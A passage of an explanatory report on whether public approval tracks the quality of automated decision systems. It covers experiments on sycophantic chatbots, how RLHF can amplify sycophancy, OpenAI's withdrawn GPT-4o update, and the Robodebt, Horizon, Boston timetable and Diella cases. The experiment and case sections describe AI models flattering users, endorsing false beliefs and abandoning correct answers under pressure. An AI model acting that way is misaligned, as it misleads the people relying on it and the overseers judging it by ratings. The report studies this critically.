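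Real satisfaction is less extreme than this, and the Masters experiment gives a rough idea of how much the difference in refusals would matter. In that experiment, a bad result lowered a person's fairness rating by 1.03 points. Y refuses 6% more of all claimants than X, so its average rating would be about 0.06 points lower (0.06 × 1.03). Known bias lowered ratings by 0.40 points for everyone who saw the table, including those who passed. If claimants knew that X was biased in the same way and Y was not, Y's average rating would be about 0.34 points higher than X's.

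A person's own result can therefore affect that person more than known bias does, even though known bias has more effect on a system's average rating. On these figures, a biased system would have to refuse about 38 percentage points fewer people than an unbiased one to be equally popular. The calculation assumes that benefit claimants would all read and understand the error rates and react as the Mechanical Turk workers did. If nobody publishes the error rates, only the 0.06-point difference in favour of X remains.

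A claimant could try to work out from their own case which system they are dealing with. Suppose they start out thinking X and Y are equally likely.

| What the claimant knows | Chance of this under X | Chance of this under Y | Chance that the system is X |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was eligible and it refused me" | 3.75% | 1.25% | 75% |
| "I was eligible and it paid me" | 96.25% | 98.75% | 49% |
| "It refused me, and I don't know whether I was eligible" | 13% | 19% | 41% |

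Claimants who are certain they are eligible learn a good deal about the system from a refusal, but only one in 80 eligible people is refused under Y and about one in 27 under X. The other eligible claimants learn almost nothing from being paid. The last row shows, surprisingly, that someone who has no idea whether they qualify should think slightly better of the system after a refusal, because the more accurate system refuses more people. In the experiments, people who got a bad result thought worse of the system.

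Evidence from many cases is much stronger than evidence from one. Among 1,000 eligible claimants, X would wrongly refuse about 38 and Y about 13. A charity advising these claimants could notice the difference, but it would miss the wrongful payments.

### When results do inform people

Publishing error rates would help, but people can misread them. Utz (2024), in *How Gender and Type of Algorithmic Group Discrimination Influence Ratings*, showed people how often a bank's algorithm had mistakenly granted loans to members of different groups. In one version, it made this mistake with 10.8% of men and 6.2% of women, so it was more lenient towards men. Only 47% of participants who saw these figures recognised this, and 29% thought the algorithm favoured women, perhaps because a higher error rate sounds like worse treatment. When the rates for men and women were almost identical, only 30% recognised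 that the algorithm treated all groups equally.

An agency could avoid some of this confusion by stating separately how many eligible people it refuses and how many ineligible people it pays. A single accuracy figure would correctly rank Y (97%) above X (87%), but claimants who care mostly about wrongful refusals couldn't tell from it whether a system had reached high accuracy by refusing too many people. Openness can also make people more alert to bias. In the Masters experiment, the biased error rates lowered fairness ratings by about half a point more when the organisation published details of the algorithm.

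Results are more informative when somebody can check them. People who could see whether loan applicants had repaid rated the statistical model lower once it made mistakes, but a real bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. People rarely complain about wrongful payments, so a benefits agency has to investigate some of the claims it has paid, including ones that look ordinary.

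The people a system harms can also be too few to change its average rating much. If each of the 3,000 people whom X wrongly refuses rated it three points lower than they otherwise would, the average across all claimants would fall by only 0.09 points. Esch, Werner and colleagues warn that designers who aim for the highest average satisfaction may neglect minorities. They add that people who keep getting bad results may stop trusting and using AI systems, which would also remove them from any survey of users.

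Counting complaints gives these people more weight, but the count depends on who complains. If everyone who is refused complains, the agency would get 13,000 complaints about X and 19,000 about Y, and Y would look worse. If only eligible people complain, it would get 3,000 about X and 1,000 about Y. An auditor who checked 100 random refusals would avoid this problem and find about 23 wrong ones under X and 5 under Y. Checking 100 random payments would turn up about 11 wrong ones under X and 2 or 3 under Y.

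## How users rate AI that agrees with them, and what happens when systems are trained on those ratings

Chatbot users can read every reply, argue, ask again and leave, so they see much more of the system than a claimant, who usually sees one letter. Researchers can also alter a chatbot's behavior through its hidden instructions, then ask people who don't know about the change what they think of the chatbot. Because these experiments vary the system itself, whereas most experiments on official decisions varied only how a system was described, they come closest to a direct test of whether people prefer AI that serves them well.

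These experiments mostly vary sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Here the AI should serve the user, and users tend to say they want the truth. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value when describing what they want from AI. Naveed and Fain then tested whether people rate a more truthful AI higher when they use one.

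### Four versions of one chatbot

The researchers compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The default version got no extra instructions. The "objective" version had to put accuracy ahead of agreement and hold its position unless the user gave it a real reason to change. The "soft" sycophantic version had to start by agreeing and raise any concerns gently. The "hard" sycophantic version had to back down whenever the user objected and could never tell users they were wrong.

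To measure accuracy, Naveed and Fain gave each version two sets of questions. The first was a neutral test of general knowledge. In the second, a simulated user kept challenging the chatbot's answers and arguing for wrong ones. Separately, 200 people each talked with one version about content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics, then rated it on five-point scales. The table shows how far each version's ratings exceeded those of the objective version.

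| | Objective | Default | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on neutral questions | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Accuracy under pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Respect, compared with objective | – | +0.78 | +0.71 | +0.81 |
| Satisfaction, compared with objective | – | +0.64 | +0.47 | +0.52 |

All four versions of the chatbot had about the same knowledge, but the objective one was by far the best at keeping its correct answers under pressure. People found it the least respectful and least satisfying version, and trusted it 0.52 points less than the default. But more sycophancy did not always bring higher ratings. People rated the default and hard versions about the same, even though the default was right 59.6% of the time under pressure and the hard version 8.7%.

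This doesn't show that people knowingly prefer wrong answers. Participants discussed opinions, so they had little chance to notice whether the chatbot would give up a correct fact under pressure. Tone also varied with accuracy. The objective version was told to skip unnecessary praise and keep its answers short, while the two sycophantic versions were told to be warm. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that people may have disliked how the objective version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. An equally accurate but more polite chatbot might have scored as well as the sycophantic versions.

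The objective version also had little visible benefit. In a second study, 198 people wrote two complaint emails and revised them after feedback from one of the four versions. The final emails were about equally good whichever version people used. In the discussions, people became less confident in their opinion in 13.9% of conversations with the objective version, compared with 3.6% with the default. Losing confidence on a contested question could be a sign of careful thought, but it may not feel like good service to the user.

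### Taking the user's side

Personal advice gives an AI more room to please, since there is often no fact to check. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments on such advice with 1,604 people. In the first, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum whose users vote on who is in the wrong. In each case, the users had blamed the person who posted the story. Participants read either a reply from the AI model GPT-4o that excused that person or a rewritten reply that agreed with the forum's users. In the second experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds.

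In both experiments, people who got the sycophantic AI rated its responses 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. They also trusted it more, became more convinced that they were in the right, and were less willing to apologise or make amends. When they described the AI in their own words, they mentioned its objectivity about as often as people who had talked to the non-sycophantic version, apparently because they mistook its agreement for an impartial opinion.

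The second experiment, however, compared the sycophantic AI with a harsh one. The researchers instructed the sycophantic AI to treat the user's actions as reasonable and the other AI to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, whatever the user had done. Nobody checked who was to blame in those conflicts, whereas the first experiment had the forum's verdict as an outside standard. Some participants may therefore have preferred the sycophantic AI because it judged them correctly.

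In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral AI that gave several perspectives without taking a side. They also gave all their AIs the same instructions on tone and style, which makes it much less likely that differences in manners explain the results. In one of their five studies, 500 people had a short conversation about a personal situation with each of three unlabelled AIs (sycophantic, neutral and challenging) and then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic AI received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance.

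People who chose the sycophantic AI tended to say that it understood them best. They were no more likely than the others to say that their chosen AI gave the most useful advice, while people who chose the challenging AI more often said that it gave the most objective advice. So many people seem to have known what they were choosing. An AI that offers comfort may be a good choice for someone who wants it after a bad day, and the study had no independent measure of which AI gave the best advice. But a developer who saw only the choices couldn't tell whether people had chosen an AI for comfort or for good advice, and would conclude that the sycophantic AI was the best of the three.

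### When flattery lowers trust

People do object to heavy flattery. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, had about 1,000 people read conflicts at work or in private life, each followed by an AI's reply. The replies were critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic or "hyper-sycophantic", which meant they glorified the user's point of view. Trust in the AI and ratings of its competence rose from critical replies to neutral or affirmative ones, then fell once the replies became sycophantic. Ratings of warmth followed the same pattern, except in conflicts in personal relationships, where hyper-sycophantic replies seemed warmer than sycophantic ones.

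This result conflicts less with the other studies than it first appears to. In the first experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the sycophantic replies were real GPT-4o messages that took the user's side without glorifying it. In Naveed and Fain's study, the strongly sycophantic version did no better than a default that was already agreeable. These results all fit a preference for moderate agreement that weakens or reverses when the flattery becomes obvious.

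Yu and Rau also made flattery easier to notice than it usually is. Participants could compare a series of replies, and for each one they answered questions such as whether the AI was "siding with me just to please me", which would make most people suspicious. Someone alone with one chatbot isn't asked such questions. Noticing flattery may not stop it from influencing people, though. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that warnings changed how people saw a sycophantic AI but not how much it swayed them.

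An AI can agree with users in harmful ways without obviously flattering them, which is a problem for the idea that public acceptance tracks alignment. For example, it could tell a user politely, with a few reservations, that it was reasonable to stop speaking to a sister over a small loan. People who dislike gushing praise would have no reason to rate that reply lower.

### Sharing a person's decision or their reasons

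An adviser can agree with what someone wants to do but disagree about why, or the reverse. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) separated these two kinds of agreement in a study of 121 people. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers, and chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision.

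One dilemma was whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. For a participant who valued caring for others above achievement, the first adviser recommended keeping the family time because being present is how a parent cares. This matched the participant's values in both decision and reasoning. The second also recommended keeping the family time, but because it left the participant free for a bigger job later, so only its decision matched. The third recommended the promotion because the extra money would help to look after the children, so only its reasoning matched.

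The third kind of adviser was the most popular, with 40% of choices, compared with 31% for the one that fully agreed and 29% for the one that shared only the decision. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative to their own view if it starts from things they care about. But the researchers inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire instead of asking for it. A parent who cares most about family may well want the promotion for the family's sake, in which case the adviser classed as disagreeing actually agreed with them.

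Participants then considered the same three advisers for new tasks, without seeing what the advisers would do, and this time could refuse them all. They did so in 12% of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38% when it would act for them. Consulting and acting are best compared with each other because they used the same six tasks, including replying to a hostile comment and screening job applicants, while drafting used different ones. People with stronger values were more likely to refuse to consult an adviser or let it draft.

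Refusing to delegate is a sensible precaution when an adviser's future behaviour is uncertain. But people who did delegate showed no preference for the adviser that shared both their decisions and their reasons. They chose each of the three advisers about a third of the time, as they would have by picking at random. As the AI gained control, acceptance fell by similar amounts for all three, much as an AI label lowers acceptance of good and bad systems alike.

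### Ratings from real conversations

Outside experiments, chatbot users can rate responses with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and companies can use these ratings to train the next version. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied what users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, rate highly. They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that the AI might leave the user with false beliefs, make moral judgments for them, or take over decisions that ought to reflect their own values. Examples include confirming that relatives are spying on the user, declaring a partner "toxic", and writing a break-up message for the user to send word for word.

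An AI classifier searched 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The severe form of the most common problem, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. The user ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations, rated over about a year.

Users gave conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential a higher than average share of thumbs-up ratings, for all three kinds of disempowerment. Among conversations with signs that harm had already happened, ratings were well below average when users had acted on the AI's words or adopted its moral judgments against their own values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs.

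The difference probably comes from whether users realize that something went wrong. Someone who sends the AI's message to an ex-partner and then writes "it wasn't me" does, while someone who now believes in a conspiracy thinks the AI has helped them see it. The low ratings in the first group partly reflect how the researchers identified these cases, since regret was one of the signs they used. Sharma and colleagues also can't tell how the same users would have rated a better reply, and people who click the rating buttons may differ from those who don't. Still, the ratings for these conversations were higher than they should have been if users had found them unpleasant at the time.

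### How a rating becomes a habit

Developers commonly train a chatbot on people's preferences in two stages. First, raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second AI, called a preference model or reward model, to predict which answer they will prefer. It gives each answer a score. In the usual version,

P(raters prefer answer A to answer B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

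Next, the chatbot writes many answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from where it started. Once the new version is in use, people's ratings of it can go into the next round. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the same two stages and identifies a form of rater bias that predicts when the learned reward will favour agreement over correctness. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the name for this kind of training.)

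A simplified case shows how much a small bias can matter. Suppose that users often state a false belief, and the chatbot either agrees or corrects them. Let p be the share of comparisons in which raters prefer the agreeing answer. If training reaches the best balance between the score and the penalty, then

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (p ÷ (1 − p))^k

The odds are the chance of agreeing divided by the chance of correcting, and k measures how heavily training weights the score relative to the penalty. The chatbot in the table starts out agreeing with 30% of false beliefs.

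| Raters who prefer the agreeing answer | Before training | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 30% | 14% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 55% | 30% | 54% | 76% | 96% |

Even if raters prefer agreement only 55% of the time, the chatbot they help to train can end up agreeing with nearly every false belief. By the same formula, if raters lean slightly towards correction, training nearly eliminates such agreement. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether p, the rate at which raters prefer agreement, is above or below one half when the user is wrong.

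*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people prefer agreeable AI answers, using three collections of human comparisons. In all three, raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one. The overall gap was 10.6 percentage points in an Anthropic dataset rated by crowdworkers, 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena (a public website where people compare AI models), and 1.5 points in Community Alignment (a dataset from five countries). Much of this preference was harmless, because raters often preferred agreement when the user was right.

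The three sets differed more when users made unsound claims about morality or personal relationships. Raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena and by 3.4 points in Anthropic's set. In Community Alignment, they favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. Raters' taste for flattery therefore depends on who they are and what the developer asks them to judge, so training on their ratings does not always reward it.

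Training on ratings also doesn't explain all sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. Before any training as assistants, the models sided with a user's stated opinion about 72% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. After training to imitate example conversations, they did so 80% to 92% of the time. The next stage, training on preferences, made little difference to most scores. Across three tests of sycophancy and three models, it raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points.

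Sharma and colleagues used a standard Anthropic preference model to choose among up to 32 answers to prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. This didn't change the share of disempowering replies much. Developers therefore can't assume that training on preferences will create sycophancy or remove it.

### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

None of these studies tested what happens when a company adds live ratings from its users to the training of a popular chatbot. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

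The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update also included other changes, such as better use of the chatbot's memory of its users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. This was the company's early assessment and not a controlled test, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the problem came from the ratings.

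The decision to launch is clearer evidence. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and it did well on OpenAI's automatic tests. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process. It chose the users' approval over the testers' impressions, which it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, decided within two days that the model was not behaving as it should, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. Cheng and colleagues note that there was also a public backlash. Public opinion arguably helped correct in days a mistake that the company's own process had let through, but this flattery was strong enough for people to notice and mock. A model that agreed a little too often, in a measured tone, might have passed the same user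 test and stayed in use.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help with advice that people soon regret, but it may not help much with sycophancy that stays pleasant. In their longest study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to one of three AIs or to none, and those with an AI discussed personal topics with it over three weeks. Those with the sycophantic AI kept finding their conversations more helpful than those with the neutral one did, and they felt more understood as the weeks went on. They also ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), which a company would have missed if it had tracked only satisfaction with its chatbot.

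OpenAI's other remedy was to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when users like the model. The tests give the company evidence that doesn't depend on users' approval.

### From personal assistants to public authorities

Some of these findings apply poorly to a tax office such as HMRC. People choose a chatbot and can switch to another, so its maker gains by pleasing them. HMRC's claimants can't switch, and HMRC can't agree with all of them, because agreeing with a claimant costs public money and may break the law. An agency under pressure to save money instead has a reason to be too hard on claimants.

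Park and colleagues' findings on refusal don't directly apply to AI authorities either. Their participants were free to refuse to let an AI act on their behalf, but people often can't refuse an authority's decisions. The result is still in the same direction as research on staff management, where people objected more to an algorithm that made the decision than to one that advised.

An agency could still run into trouble if it trained or chose its systems on claimants' ratings. In the earlier example, the less accurate of the two benefits systems was more popular because it paid more people, so an agency that chose by satisfaction would pick it even without any flattery. If the agency chose each new version the same way, the system would move further towards paying everybody.

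The findings apply more directly to a chatbot that answers claimants' questions. Suppose the mother asks one whether her holiday could affect her payments and says she is sure it can't. A sycophantic chatbot might reassure her, and she might give it five stars and throw away her boarding passes. A more accurate one would tell her to keep proof of her return, and she might find it officious. According to Tyler, respect is one of the things people look for in an authority, and the objective version in Naveed and Fain's experiment scored worst on it. An agency can soften its chatbot's wording without harm, but it should check separately whether the advice is still right.

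If HMRC gave its caseworkers an AI assistant and trained it on their ratings, the assistant would learn to please them, as it would any other users. A caseworker might write that a family has obviously moved abroad and ask the assistant to check the file. A sycophantic assistant would find reasons to agree, and the caseworker would probably rate it well, while the family would have no chance to rate it.

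Personalization could make this worse. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. An assistant that remembers a caseworker's past suspicions would have similar information. None of these experiments involved officials, who may be more alert to flattery in their own field than members of the public discussing their private lives. But a hybrid decision is supposed to benefit from two separate judgments, and an AI that has learned to repeat the official's view doesn't provide a second one.

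## How four public systems came to be accepted or rejected

Experimenters can set how good a system is and vary what people see of it, but nobody can do this with a real institution. The quality of a public system may emerge only years later, through a court case or an inquiry. But real cases show that a public system needs the acceptance of ministers, auditors, tribunals and judges as well as that of the people it decides about, and most experiments leave this out. Officials see totals, contracts and assurances from the department in charge, while a person who receives a demand for money sees one letter but sometimes knows that it is wrong.

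Four cases show how far the two kinds of acceptance can differ: Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments; Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system; a school timetable that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) computed for Boston; and Diella, a chatbot that Albania's prime minister calls a minister. Robodebt, which applied a fixed formula, and Horizon were both conventional software. They provide good evidence about how people come to accept a computer's authority, but little evidence about how modern AI models behave. Boston's timetable came from an optimisation algorithm, which searches for the schedule that best meets goals people set. Diella is the only one of the four that uses the technology behind today's chatbots.

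### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, used Robodebt to reclaim benefits it believed it had overpaid. The tax office records what a person earns in a year, but the benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight. Robodebt divided the year's income by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight. Centrelink could use this average to raise a debt unless the person produced payslips or bank statements showing different earnings.

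Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and truthfully reports no income while claiming benefits for the other 13 fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200, averaging gives

false debt = 13 × 0.5 × (A$26,000 ÷ 26 − A$200) = A$5,200

The student owes nothing. The average would be right for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight, so the method failed mainly for people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to move on and off benefits.

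In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved the settlement of a class action over the scheme. He said it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The Daily Aus' *Crude and cruel* (2023) also puts the total at over A$1.7 billion. In law, the error rate for debts based only on averages was 100%, because an average can't prove that anyone was overpaid in a particular fortnight. Some of these people may have owed money, but finding out how many would require the fortnightly records that the scheme didn't use.

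According to Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, officials knew about the legal problem from the start. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examined the checks that might have stopped the scheme "but did not or could not": government lawyers, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the information commissioner. InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023) reports that the commission's head, former Queensland chief justice Catherine Holmes, condemned "dishonesty and collusion" and referred senior figures for civil and criminal prosecution.

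The tribunal case shows that an appeal can succeed for one person without serving as a warning about the whole scheme. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaging could not establish a debt. Centrelink did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so the ruling helped the person who brought the case while the agency kept sending the same demands to others. A month later the Ombudsman published a report that criticised Centrelink's communication with the public but did not challenge the scheme's legality, and ministers could then cite it in the scheme's defence.

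The people who received the letters objected early, and by January 2017 they were collecting their stories on a website called #NotMyDebt. Murphy recorded that the government had recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 people, or 88% of those it had pursued. This high recovery rate is not a reliable sign that people accepted the scheme. Some presumably believed the figure in the letter. Others were being called by debt collectors, and the government could also take the money from later benefits or tax refunds without their agreement.

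The Robodebt scheme's legal defence failed in November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato had no valid basis. The royal commission's findings were not published until July 2023, eight years after the scheme began. In his statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the commission's description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

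### Horizon

In 1999 the Post Office began to install Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of its branches. Horizon calculated how much cash a branch should hold, and if the till held less, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster. The Post Office could also prosecute subpostmasters itself for theft or false accounting, without going through the police or the public prosecutor. If a fault recorded a £1,000 deposit twice, Horizon's figure would include £1,000 that no customer had handed over. The accounts would look the same as if the subpostmaster had taken the money.

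About 1,000 subpostmasters were wrongfully prosecuted, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. Sir Wyn Williams's public inquiry found that the scandal may have led to at least 13 suicides, as Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025) reports.

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. Until 1999, the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been operating properly. Parliament repealed that rule on the advice of the Law Commission, which thought it impractical. The repeal left defendants to raise any doubt about the computer, just as the Post Office was installing Horizon across the country.

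The presumption sounds reasonable because most computers do work most of the time. But a court doesn't see a random sample of a computer's output. Suppose that in one year, faults create a large false shortfall in 50 of 10,000 branches, and theft causes a real one in another 50. Horizon would have kept correct accounts for 99.5% of branches, yet half of the large shortfalls would be false. In general,

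share of shortfalls that are false = false shortfalls ÷ (false shortfalls + real shortfalls)

If most subpostmasters are honest, real shortfalls are rare, so even a very reliable system can be wrong in a large share of the cases that reach court.

Subpostmasters could rarely raise the doubt that the law required, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the technical records. Many later recalled being told that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon, which gave those who believed it reason to doubt their own bookkeeping. Many also pleaded guilty to false accounting, often hoping to avoid a theft charge or prison. To outsiders, each guilty plea looked like an admission that Horizon was right, and each conviction made the next prosecution look better founded.

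The Post Office vouched for Horizon but knew more about its faults than it admitted. Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims* reports that Williams was satisfied that Post Office employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors. The Morning Star quotes his finding that senior people knew of bugs in the original version but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Nigel Railton, the Post Office's chair, admitted in its statement *We apologise unreservedly* that the organisation had not listened to postmasters.

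*Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. Ten years later, Alan Bates and more than 500 others won their case in the High Court, where Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds more.

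The government set up the inquiry in September 2020, and it held 226 days of hearings and heard 298 witnesses, according to the law firm Hodge Jones & Allen's *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's Report*. The inquiry's first volume, published in July 2025, covers compensation and the effects on people's lives (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read*, 2025). The government was still responding to recommendations about redress that October (Department for Business and Trade, *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)*, 2025).

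The 2024 statute cleared people whose convictions rested on Horizon but did not change the rule for evidence from other computer systems. Criminal courts still start from the presumption that those systems worked. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on how the courts should treat computer evidence in future.

### Boston's school start times

Boston Public Schools wanted its teenagers to start school later, because research links later starts to more sleep and better results. But start times also affect how many buses a city needs, because a bus can take children to an early school and then go back for those at a later one. A city with 900 bus runs each morning needs 900 buses if all its schools start together, but only 300 if start times are staggered so that each bus can make three runs. GBH's *Boston Public Schools reverses decision to change start times* (2017)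 reports that officials said they had to move primary schools earlier to keep transport costs down.

The MIT team had already won the district's competition to design better bus routes. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, a paper about the project, reports that the routing algorithm cut the fleet by 7% in the summer of 2017 and that the district used it for two years running. That was about 50 buses, according to UVA Darden's *Optimization for school schedules*. The team then computed start times for the whole district, and all seven members of the School Committee approved the policy on 6 December 2017.

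Families learned their schools' new times the following night. The Henderson School, for example, would start at 7:15 instead of 8:30, as WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) reported. Within days, more than 5,300 people had signed a petition against the plan, according to adamg's *Angry elementary-school parents to descend on School Committee meeting en masse* (2017). On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the plan.

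The district had serious reasons for the plan. Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018) reports that the district wanted high schools to start later, no primary school to finish after 4 p.m., and the savings on buses to go back into the school system. The district also meant to distribute start times equitably across the city. An existing timetable is not fair just because families have arranged their lives around it. Some people will have inconvenient times under any schedule, and under the old one they included teenagers who had to start school early. The people who would have gained from the change, many of them teenagers, had less reason to attend meetings than parents whose mornings were about to be disrupted.

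The parents also had serious objections. An earlier start means an earlier finish, so families would have had to pay for more after-school care. One mother, Sarena Nichol, said the change would make it hard to find a job that fitted around her pickup times, according to WHDH's *Boston Public Schools announce they will not change school start times*. The Boston Teachers Union objected in *BPS start time process showed little respect for parents, students* that some schools' times would move by as much as two hours and that children as young as four might start at 7:15. The parents' group QUEST said in a statement that the decision was "not racially equitable" and likely to harm families of colour.

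Both sides appealed to equity, and both could have been right, depending on whether equity is measured by start times or by lost income. A schedule can give every neighbourhood the same share of early starts and still hurt some families much more than others. A parent who can work from home may find a 7:15 start tiresome, while one who is paid by the hour and can't choose shifts may lose their job because of it.

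People also disagreed about which school hours they wanted. The Dorchester Reporter's *Outcry over start times at BPS meeting in Mattapan* quotes a teacher at a Mattapan school who called a change to a 4 p.m. finish "a punishment" for a school that liked its 7:30 start. The Henderson's parents would presumably have been glad of a later start. The district's own survey found parents with opposing preferences in every school, according to *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), which also reports that 105 of the city's 125 schools (84%) would have had new times. A timetable that suits more families on average can still be a bad surprise for many, because nearly everyone has arranged work and childcare around the old one.

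*Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019) reports that the district consulted about 10,000 students, relatives and staff through 17 meetings and other outreach, but nobody showed them how the plan would change their own school's hours or let them experiment with the model. Parents could support letting teenagers sleep later without agreeing to a 7:15 start at the Henderson. Chang conceded that the outreach "was not deep enough".

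Many parents blamed the algorithm. "Your algorithm does not value our kids," one told the School Committee. But the same researchers' bus routes had stayed in use, so opposition to algorithms in general can't explain the revolt. A new start time changes the whole family's day, while a new route may move a child's stop by a street or two. Officials had chosen the goals and cost limits that led to the new start times.

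The schedule never ran, so no one can say whether rejecting it was a mistake. Nobody measured how much longer the teenagers would have slept or how many parents would have lost work. Arthur Delarue, one of the algorithm's designers, later worked on start times for San Francisco's 133 public schools. In that case, California had passed a law requiring later starts before anyone computed a timetable.

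### Albania's AI minister

The Albanian government launched Diella in January 2025 as a chatbot on its public services website. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta* (Pérez, 2026). That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister who would oversee public procurement and could not take bribes. He promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption" (Tirana Times, 2025).

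This appealed to distrust of human officials. Channels TV notes that Albania ranked 80th out of 180 countries in Transparency International's corruption index, and that the mayor of Tirana was in detention on suspicion of corruption over public contracts. The American experiment on welfare applications found that support for an AI depends on the official it would replace, and an AI can easily seem better than a procurement officer whom the public suspects of taking bribes.

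Diella had much less legal power than its title suggested. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that two presidential decrees that September made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister, and that the list of cabinet members did not include it. A month after the announcement, DW found no evidence that Diella had a real part in any decision, and the government had not disclosed its training data, its code or who supervised it. Besmir Semanaj, an information technology specialist, told DW that it was "just a chatbot". In August 2026, the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

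Rama therefore controlled the system by decree, while AKSHI controlled it in practice. The opposition leader Sali Berisha, who has himself faced accusations of graft, asked, "Who will control Diella?" The question became more pressing when prosecutors accused AKSHI's director and deputy director of rigging tenders for a criminal group. IntelliNews reported in August that the investigation was continuing, that the court had indicted nobody, and that Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. The allegations are not evidence that the software is corrupt, but even though it can't take a bribe, it can be no more independent than the people who choose its data and decide what happens to its output.

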